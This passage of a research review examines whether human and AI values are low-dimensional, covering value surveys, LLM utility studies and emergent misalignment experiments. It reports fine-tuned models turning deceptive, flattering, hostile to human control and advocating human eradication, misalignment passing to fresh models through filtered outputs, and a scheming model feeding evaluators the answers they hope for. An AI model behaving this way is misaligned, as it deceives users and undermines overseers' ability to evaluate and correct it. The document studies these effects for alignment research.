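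Near-agreement has almost the same effect. If 990 people answer 6 to the agony question and ten answer 5, the variance is about 0.01. In the study by Schwartz and colleagues, the variance for *power–resources* (the wish for wealth and control over resources) was about 1.5, which is about 150 times as large. Rescaling every question to the same variance would give the agony question equal weight, but all of its variation would come from ten people, some of whom may have ticked the wrong box. Subtracting each person's average rating would also make the answers vary, but only because people differ in how they rate everything else.

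Real data show a milder version of this. Of the 19 values, caring for family and friends had the highest average rating on the six-point scale, 5.41, and the smallest standard deviation, 0.60. Power–resources, which includes the wish for wealth, had the lowest average, 3.05, and the largest standard deviation, 1.22. An analysis of these raw variances would therefore give the wish for wealth about four times as much weight as caring for family and friends. The scale may explain part of the difference, because it leaves little room for variation near its upper end.

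Researchers who want to explain why people differ have little reason to ask about agony. Schwartz defines values as varying in importance, and none of his definitions of 19 particular values mentions pain. The closest values are hedonism, which concerns pleasure, and personal security, which concerns safety in one's immediate environment.

An AI system could therefore score like a typical person on all 19 values in the questionnaire and still be indifferent to agony. Few people would accept a future that it optimised. Matching people on these 19 values also does not limit how many other shared values it might lack.

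The missing dimension would appear if the sample included minds that lacked the value. If 500 people all answered 6 to the agony question and 500 machines all answered 1, the variance would be 6.25, about four times that of power–resources among people.

The questionnaires are more useful for the narrower problem of adjusting an AI system to one person or community when it already has the values people share. The low participation ratio suggests that a fairly small number of adjustments would cover much of the difference between the shared values and those of that person or community. Training on human writing may well give a system the shared values, since nearly all writers want to avoid agony, but surveys of people cannot test whether it does. Studies that give these questionnaires to language models and place the models on Schwartz's circle cannot test this either.

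## The structure of the values that language models express

The small-target argument is about the goals of AIs, which surveys of people don't measure. Researchers have also studied the values that language models express in the advice they write and the choices they make when asked. Some of these studies count factors, as psychologists do with people. Others test whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as one set of values. A model could pass that test with any number of factors, because a consistent ranking of outcomes can depend on hundreds of values.

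### From 123 values to five factors

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a list of values from models' output instead of using one from psychology. They used one language model to split text into short statements that reflect a value, such as a recommendation to take a challenging course to help one's career. Another model named the values behind each statement. Together with lists from earlier studies, these made 1,183 distinct names. Removing near-duplicates left 123, including equity, honesty, thrill-seeking and punctuality.

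Ye and colleagues then generated one request for advice for each value, usually a dilemma, and put all 123 requests to 693 "subjects". A scoring model rated how far each subject's replies supported or opposed each value. They applied principal component analysis to the resulting 693-by-123 table. The eigenvalues fell steeply and levelled off around the fifth or sixth, and they kept five factors.

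| Factor | Values with the strongest links to it | Strongest correlation with one of Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (0.65) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−0.78) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security (0.62) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement (0.66) |
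| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | Universalism (0.47) |

Two of these factors resemble the axes of Schwartz's circle. Risk-taking aligns with self-direction and stimulation and is opposed to security, conformity and tradition. Social responsibility aligns with benevolence and universalism and is opposed to power. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) finds a similar layout among ten directions inside a model, one for each of Schwartz's values. Two components explain 72.5% of the variance among these directions.

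Ye and colleagues also tested how well the five factors fit data they had held back. On one common index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four higher-order values 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On another index, where lower is better, the five factors scored 0.12, slightly worse than the four higher-order values (0.10) and the ten values (0.11). The comparison was uneven because the five factors came from half of the same data, whereas a program matched the 123 values to Schwartz's by similarity of meaning.

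The factors carry some information about behaviour. They correctly predicted which of two models was safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four values and 74% for his ten, although the margins of error overlap.

The factors also leave a good deal out. Ye and colleagues dropped about 30 of the 123 values to make the factors clearer and more reliable, much as psychologists drop questions that fit poorly. Among the values they kept, honesty correlates at only about 0.5 with the social responsibility factor, which therefore explains about a quarter of the variation in honesty.

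### Mostly the same models in different roles

The 693 subjects are 33 models, each with 21 different prompts. One prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant. Nineteen instruct it to answer as an assistant that desires one of Schwartz's 19 values, such as an exciting life or obedience to all rules and laws. The last instructs it to show concern for animals. So 660 of the 693 subjects are models playing a role, and 19 of the 20 roles come from Schwartz's theory, which the study also uses for comparison. This made it likely that something like Schwartz's axes would appear in the results.

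Ye and colleagues gave models roles to cover a wide range of values, arguing that changing the randomness of a model's answers does not produce enough variety. Companies also commonly give models roles. But the target volume depends on how trained systems differ from one another, and the study's sample for that question is at most 33 models. Seventeen of them belong to three families (GPT, Llama and Qwen), so the number of independent cases is lower still.

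Prompting models into roles can make the count of factors much too low. Suppose that trained models differ independently on 100 values, with a variance of 1 on each. The participation ratio is 100. Now suppose the values fall into five groups of 20, and researchers prompt every model into many roles. Each role shifts all the values in a group by the same amount, independently of the other groups and with a variance of 4. The first five eigenvalues are then 81 and the other 95 are 1, so the participation ratio drops to 7.6, even though the trained models still differ in 100 independent ways.

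Assigning roles in the prompts can also make the count too high. If all 33 models gave nearly the same advice by default, most of the five factors would come from the prompts rather than from differences between the models.

Removing the roles creates a different problem, as *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found. The researchers had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements, with each model repeating the task ten times at each of two randomness settings. The people's rankings gave three factors, which represent typical viewpoints rather than separate values. For models, the researchers analysed the variation between repeated rankings. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave almost the same ranking every time. When repeats are too similar to vary in three dimensions, the researchers treat the comparison with people as undefined. By this method, a model that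 never changes its ranking has no factors, however many of the 140 statements matter to it.

### Where models fall among people

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They asked each model 242 of the survey's questions against 625 backgrounds that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They labelled each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, which let them place people and models in the same ten-dimensional space.

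Most of the models in their main table were further from the average person than people typically are. The average distance was 0.98 for the 12 models they class as closed and 0.75 for the ten open ones, compared with 0.53 for people. Nine of the closed models, but only one of the open ones, were closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About a tenth of respondents are of this type. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.61, was only slightly further from the average than a typical person, and the open model Hunyuan-7B, at 0.41, was closer than a typical person.

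Zhang and colleagues also compared the spread of each model's answers across backgrounds with the spread of people's answers within countries. About half of the models they examined closely varied less than the people of any country. But about 92% of the gap between models and countries came from a difference in averages rather than in spread. Measures of effective dimension subtract the average, so they would miss most of what separates these models from people.

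The narrow spread is partly a product of the method. A model's score on a question is the average of all its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, whereas each person gives one answer, and averaging reduces variation. The average person is also not a standard for acceptable values. A model that scores higher than most people on valuing new experiences might be harmless.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

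Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They repeatedly showed models two outcomes and asked which they preferred. When some models have no clear preference, they always pick option A, or always B, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

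To turn the choices into utilities, they assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. A program finds the means and variances that best match some of the choices, and the researchers test how well these predict the rest.

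Across 23 models, the predictions became more accurate as the models became larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, became rarer. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Different models' utilities also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlap.

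None of this shows that the values are low-dimensional. The fitted function has a separate mean for each of the 500 outcomes, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, which leaves 498 free parameters. A good fit is also compatible with values that most people would reject. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

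Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that a better test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which made 100 ladders of seven rungs. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from poor quality to excellent. GPT-5.5 checked that the rungs were in the right order. The researchers then compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, and recorded how often each model chose the rung. Pairing each ladder with each statement gives 3,000 curves per model. Each curve consists of seven win rates, which should never fall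 as the rungs improve.

| Model | Curves that never reverse, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning here means working through the question in writing before answering. It helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. Size was a poor predictor of performance, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

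GPT-5.4 picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder 99% of the time, so misjudging the rungs does not explain the reversals. The reversals appeared when it compared each rung with something else. With reasoning, models avoided reversals on 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom, though these figures come from just four and three ladders, respectively.

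### Why good fits and frequent reversals can both occur

GPT-5.4 Mini has produced both results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to the model's choices, and those utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. In the ladder study, 46% of the model's curves reversed at least once when it answered without reasoning. The two studies used different outcomes, but both results could occur even with the same outcomes.

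Part of the explanation is that the ladder test is strict. A curve has six moves from one rung to the next, and it fails if it falls on any of them. If each move independently had a 90% chance of not falling, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of curves would pass, which is close to Mini's score. This is the pⁿ formula from the small-target argument, applied to moves between rungs instead of values.

Most pairs in a large, mixed collection of outcomes are also easy. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and the wording of each comparison shifts the difference between two outcomes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25. A model then picks the outcome with the higher utility in 94% of random pairs. If two neighbouring rungs have utilities 0.1 apart and a comparison statement is exactly halfway between them, there is an 18% chance that the model picks the lower rung over the statement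 and the statement over the higher rung. This almost never happens if the statement is much better or much worse than both rungs.

The reversals are still evidence against a single utility function. If a model picks one rung over another 99% of the time, the fitted function should give the preferred rung a much higher mean. If the variances are similar, the model should also pick that rung more often than the other when each is compared with any third statement. When it doesn't, its choice depends on which statements it is comparing, not just on a fixed score for each.

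Ajayi and colleagues' score has the opposite weakness, because a flat curve counts as one that never reverses. A model that always chose the rung, however bad, would pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

How much error to allow is partly a choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a loose standard, which requires a model to agree with one ordering at least half the time on every pair, and a strict one, which requires 90%. A model that picks its preferred option 70% of the time meets only the loose standard.

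Another possibility is that a model has several orderings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all their tests, no single ordering with independent noise could account for the pattern of choices. A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better, as if the model followed different orderings on different occasions. Chawla and colleagues estimate between one and five orderings, depending on the model and the task.

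Some of the apparent variety in moral choices may come from confusion rather than competing value systems. One of the tasks was to say which of two American cities has more people, and it took 4.9 orderings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers, even though there is only one correct ordering of cities by population.

### What these results would mean for the size of the target

Suppose trained systems actually varied along factors like those of Ye and colleagues. Their social responsibility factor covers 43 values, and its reliability of 0.96 implies an average correlation of about 0.34 between them. In the one-factor model, if every score only has to be above average, about 1 goal in 230 passes, so hitting the target takes 8 bits, compared with 43 if the values were independent. If every score instead has to be within half a standard deviation of the average, hitting the target takes at least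 48 bits, compared with 60 for independent values. As in the earlier examples, having few factors enlarges the target far more if more of each value is always acceptable than if the values have to be in the right balance.

An incoherent system does not have one position in goal space, which could make it less dangerous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected values concerns a machine that pushes a single objective as far as it can. A system whose preferences depend on which options it is comparing would push less steadily in any one direction, so a neglected value might not fall to its lowest level.

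It could also make the system harder to trust. If a system acts on an unacceptable ordering in 5% of its decisions, it has a 99.4% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent decisions. Where one bad decision could be irreversible, every ordering the system might use has to be acceptable, which is stricter than requiring one acceptable goal.

The incoherence also may not last. Reasoning raised the share of curves without reversals by 17 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 33 for Nano, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training signal. But greater coherence would not bring a system's goals closer to human values, since even a paperclip maximiser is perfectly coherent.

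### Stated values and the goals that drive action

All of these studies measure what models write when someone asks them for advice, a ranking or a choice. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review such research in *Large language model psychometrics*. They treat the results as systematic patterns in responses and make no claim about an inner psychological state. The small-target argument, however, is about whatever determines what a system does, especially when the system has a great deal of power.

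Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between the two. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer just over 60% of the time. However, these answers are still only statements, so they don't show how the models would act.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing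 which version each came from.

Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, since telling the models directly how important it was to do well produced the better entry 77% of the time. Models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Some values therefore affected the models' work, but the finer rankings that the utilities describe had no detectable effect.

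This does not show that the models lack goals. They may not have believed that a sponsor existed, or they may try equally hard at any acceptable task, as a conscientious translator would. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' stated preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. Those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

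Stated values are also easy to change. Zhang and colleagues raised the importance that Qwen2.5-7B gave to power from 0.44 to 0.85 with a prompt alone. If a prompt can change a model's answers this much, its answers under one prompt are weak evidence about what it would do under another. A scheming model would be even harder to detect, since it would give whatever answers its developers hoped for. Its stated values could form a few clear factors and fit a utility function almost perfectly even if its actual goals were different.

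## Single directions inside models that shift many value-laden behaviours

Some researchers study the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes, rather than asking it about its values. They have found that changing these numbers in one particular way can alter many value-laden behaviours at once. This is some of the best evidence for the critics' claim that fewer things have to go right independently.

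### Estimating a direction

A language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of numbers long. These numbers are called *activations*. A *direction* is a fixed list of the same length. To measure how far a token's activations lie along a direction, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. They can also add the direction to the activations or remove it while the model writes, and see how the answers change.

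The usual way to estimate a direction is to subtract one average from another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used 50 questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. For each answer, they averaged the activations at a given layer over all the answer's tokens. If bᵢ is the average for the bad answer to question i and gᵢ the average for the good one, the direction is

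v = ((b₁ − g₁) + … + (b₅₀ − g₅₀)) / 50.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. If the bad answers averaged (3, 1) and the good ones (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). An answer with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

This calculation picks up every average difference between the two sets of answers, so if the bad answers are also shorter or blunter, the direction partly reflects length or tone. Researchers can check for this by testing the direction on new material. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, estimated a moral direction from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. Positions along this direction correlated with people's moral ratings of 464 other scenarios, but not with unrelated qualities such as the size of animals.

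### Narrow training with broad effects

Much of the evidence that value-laden traits move together comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and even advocated human eradication (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about various subjects.

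The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues saw bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. The broad effect also largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

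Domingues and colleagues measured which behaviours change together. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow sets of bad examples, giving 104 fine-tuned models, and tested these on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts. They report each change as a share of the room left for a behaviour to get worse, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

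| Behaviour | Rate before fine-tuning, lowest to highest model | Average change, bad answers | Average change, good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 40–70% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Making things up | 18–46% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 2–17% | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to human control | 0–0.6% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.2–5% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.2–10% | 0.18 | −0.02 |
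| Flattering the user | 6–48% | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 2–9% | 0.04 | −0.02 |

All eight behaviours got worse on average after training on bad answers, and the changes were strongly correlated. The participation ratio was 1.63, and shuffling the data to break the links between behaviours raised it to 7.4. The first principal component explained 77.5% of the variance and moved all eight behaviours in the same direction.

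Eight behaviours would have a participation ratio of 1.63 if every pair had a correlation of about 0.75. In the one-factor model, a fine-tuned model would then have a 22% chance of doing better than average on all eight, compared with 1 in 256 if the behaviours were independent. It would also have a 22% chance of doing worse than average on all eight.

However, part of this common factor may be how strongly the fine-tuning affected each model. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before calculating the correlations, so the correlations mostly reflect differences between models trained on the same data. These differences were large. The average change was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched. When fine-tuning affects some models much more than others, the changes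 in all eight behaviours will tend to be correlated across models, even if the behaviours have little else in common.

Deception was partly separate from the other behaviours and dominated the second component, which accounted for 9.8% of the variance. Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate of bad answers. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate, but in 68% of these pairs the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

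### Five attention heads in three models

Correlated behaviour could come from different changes inside each model. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir separately fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. They then looked for *attention heads* (components that carry information between tokens) that mattered in several of the copies.

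They estimated each copy's direction at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Then they ran the original model, replaced one head's output with that head's output from the fine-tuned copy, and measured how far this moved the activations along the copy's direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and ranked the heads by the size of the effect.

Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. All the top heads were in six neighbouring layers, which contain 96 heads. If each copy's top five were drawn at random from those 96, about 0.014 heads would be common to all three copies on average.

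To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those the original model's heads would have given. They compared this with restoring five randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Share of bad answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
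| Five random heads restored (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before, so incoherence does not explain the drop in bad answers. But the samples are small. Each percentage for a copy or its top five heads comes from 144 answers, 16 to each of nine questions. In the medical copy, restoring random heads also reduced bad answers somewhat, and the advantage of the top five over random heads could plausibly be from 2 to 20 percentage points. The experiment used only one training run per subject, and the medical copy had written all 50 pairs of answers used to estimate the directions. Bad answers also remained in every copy, so the five heads do not fully explain them.

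### Directions that do not transfer

The three copies came from the same original model, and their training sets also shared a format: requests for advice, each with a bad reply. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions agree when the format changes. They measured agreement with the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

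In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content. In another model, the directions from the original and rewritten advice had a cosine of only 0.46. In these experiments, the similarity between directions depended on the form of the examples as well as how bad they were.

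Removing the wrong direction can also make a model's behaviour worse. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave bad answers 4.5% of the time. The rate fell to 1.3% when Li and colleagues removed the direction found in that model, but rose to 15.3% when they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code.

Bad behaviour also spreads unevenly. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and judged harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise successfully predicted how well a model would behave on particular questions after narrow fine-tuning, using activations from before it.

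Nadaf found more agreement between subjects by estimating directions differently. He used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning. This model has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. It read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, differences in its length or content could not affect the result. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four main directions in which the activations differed between the two readings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

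When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, broadly bad answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced bad answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that a few directions, though more than one, can control broad misbehaviour in this model. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have worked by blocking that learning rather than by stopping the behaviour from generalising.

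### Recovery and the length of the answers

If one factor controls many behaviours, a little good training should repair them together. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to reverse the damage, and the model then stayed well behaved even when the bad advice resumed.

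The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misbehave again. They also found no consistent link between the model's behaviour and a sudden turn in its weight updates, which earlier work had treated as a sign of misalignment. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but conclude that it may be less robust than earlier demonstrations suggested.

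This finding is also a reason to be cautious about estimated directions, because a difference in length between good and bad answers can affect the average difference used to estimate them as easily as it can affect training.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give more support to the idea of a common factor. They wrote good and bad answers for 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical tutoring or summarising texts about sport. When a model was trained on bad answers from one combination, its misbehaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. But further training on good answers from most combinations brought the bad behaviour close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

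Both studies can be right. Rao and colleagues' correction concerns how few examples recovery takes and whether it lasts, while Askin and colleagues show how widely the effects of good training spread once there is enough of it. Askin and colleagues also suggest that recovery may be easier because the models had received extensive safety training. If so, the experiments show that a model can return to good behaviour it has already learned, which may be much easier than learning it for the first time.

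### Principal components of human preferences

The experiments described so far start from answers that researchers have labelled good or bad. Data on human preferences cover a wider range of qualities. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Companies use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers so that further training can favour high-scoring ones.

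Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, analysed 550,000 such pairs. Human raters made some of the choices and a GPT model made others. The researchers ran each answer through a reward model and recorded the activations just before the final score. They subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's in each pair, then applied principal component analysis to all the differences.

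Each component is a direction, so it can serve as a scoring rule that ranks answers by how far they lie along it. Reward model training is a search for a rule that gives the preferred answer the higher score as often as possible. Principal component analysis uses only how the differences vary, not which answer was preferred. Luo and colleagues show that the two methods can find similar directions under certain conditions, but not that they always do. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so someone also has to check which end people prefer.

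The derivation assumes that the differences average zero. Subtracting the mean makes this true, but it also removes exactly what the average-difference method measures. If every preferred answer beat its rival by the same amount on some quality, that quality would not appear in any component, just as the universal aversion to agony does not appear in the components from the surveys.

Luo and colleagues tested the components on a general benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, and on five specialised qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer with a reward model built on Gemma 2B. The methods in the last two rows combine 100 scoring rules, with weights based on 15 example choices for each category in the general benchmark and five for each specialised quality.

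| Method | General benchmark | Specialised qualities |
|---|---|---|
| One rule trained on the preferences | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| First component alone | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 100 random rules, weighted | 78.7% | 84.8% |
| First 100 components, weighted | 81.4% | 90.0% |

The first component did as well as a rule trained for the purpose and was the best single component overall, so it seems to capture much of what makes an answer better in general. This may be partly because the activations came from a reward model, which had already learned to separate good answers from bad ones.

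Using all 100 components added 8 percentage points on the general benchmark and 16.5 on the specialised qualities. But most of the improvement also appeared with random rules, so much of it came from fitting the weights to examples of the particular preference. The components beat random rules by 2.7 points on the general benchmark and 5.2 on the specialised qualities. Using more than 100 components brought little improvement.

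Some later components matter a lot for a single quality. The tenth picked the funnier or more entertaining answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained rule. Luo and colleagues chose the best component for each quality after seeing the test results, which inflates the 96% figure. But luck cannot explain all of it, because with about 80 test questions, the best of 100 rules that guessed at random would be right only about 65% of the time.

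These accuracies suggest that one direction is enough for a rough judgement of quality, while matching a particular preference takes many more. They do not give an effective dimension, because they are not shares of variance. Some of the preferences also conflict. The component weights that worked for scientific rigour correlated at −0.46 with those that worked for ordinary chat, so improving a model by one standard could make it worse by the other.

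### What a common factor leaves unsettled

A shared good–bad factor makes the target larger if an acceptable goal only has to avoid gross misbehaviour. Askin and colleagues' recovery results suggest that some current models have something like this factor.

A model on the good side of such a direction can still behave unacceptably in some ways. Before any bad fine-tuning, the models that Domingues and colleagues tested almost never showed hostility to human control, yet they were deceptive in 40–70% of the answers scored for deception. Gemma-4-31B had the highest deception rate, 70%, and no measurable hostility to human control. Fine-tuning causes correlated changes across behaviours, but a model can still start with an acceptable level of one behaviour and an unacceptable level of another.

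The small-target argument also depends on finer distinctions than these tests measure. A system could avoid all eight bad behaviours and still prefer a future without novelty. It is a separate question whether a direction that controls a behaviour also contains the concept behind it.

A common factor can even blur distinctions that people make easily. Cho and colleagues asked people and models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar, and designed the sentences so that the two were unrelated. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.8 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.3 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

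The same model's moral judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, so its moral judgements were distorting its judgements of grammar, not the reverse. Its estimates of what objects cost also depended on whether the sentence described a good or a bad act. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in the activations, the correlation between its estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Large closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, so the problem is not inevitable. Cho and colleagues suggest that different kinds of good may lie close together in a model before fine-tuning, and that this could explain emergent misalignment, but they have not yet tested the connection.

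The common factor also lets one mistake spread, sometimes from one model to another. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad examples until they gave bad answers 83% of the time, then used them as teachers for fresh copies of the same model. The fresh copies trained only on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, after a filter had removed any bad ones. They still gave bad answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the original model. When the fresh copies instead trained on answers they wrote themselves, with the teachers supplying only the probability of each token, the rate was 67%. Fresh copies trained on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems gave bad answers 26% of the time, even though the problems had nothing to do with values.

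## What low-dimensional fine-tuning updates say about the number of constraints

Engineers can often get most of the benefit of fine-tuning by adjusting a few hundred numbers in a model with billions of weights, and in one case they adjusted only 13. If a model can learn a skill from so few adjustments, perhaps developers need to get only a few things right to give it good values. Whether that follows depends on what the number of adjustments measures.

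### Training along a few random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the usual way to count the adjustments a task needs. Ordinary training can change each of a network's D weights separately. Li and colleagues instead trained a short list z of d numbers and calculated the weights from it:

weights = start + P × z.

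The start is the network's initial weights, and P is a fixed table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Changing one number in z moves all the weights along one random direction. If d is 1, training can only move the weights along a line. The researchers repeated the training with increasing values of d. The *intrinsic dimension* of the task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

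A toy example from Li and colleagues shows why intrinsic dimension looks like a count of constraints. A list of 1,000 numbers has to meet ten conditions: the first hundred numbers must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining ten, which they describe as the number of things one needs to get right.

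In this example, the intrinsic dimension also determines how fast the target shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Suppose someone draws all 1,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution and accepts any sum within 0.1 of its required value. Hitting the target then takes about 72 bits. Halving the tolerance adds ten bits, one for each condition rather than one for each of the 1,000 numbers.

In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic dimension in general as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. If the solutions form a flat set, this is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set, as in the toy example. But if the solutions all lie within a finite distance of each other, the exact definition gives the total number of weights, however simple the task,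 because any smaller plane might miss them. They therefore suggest that in practice it may be better to include near-solutions in the set, or to require only a high probability of meeting it.

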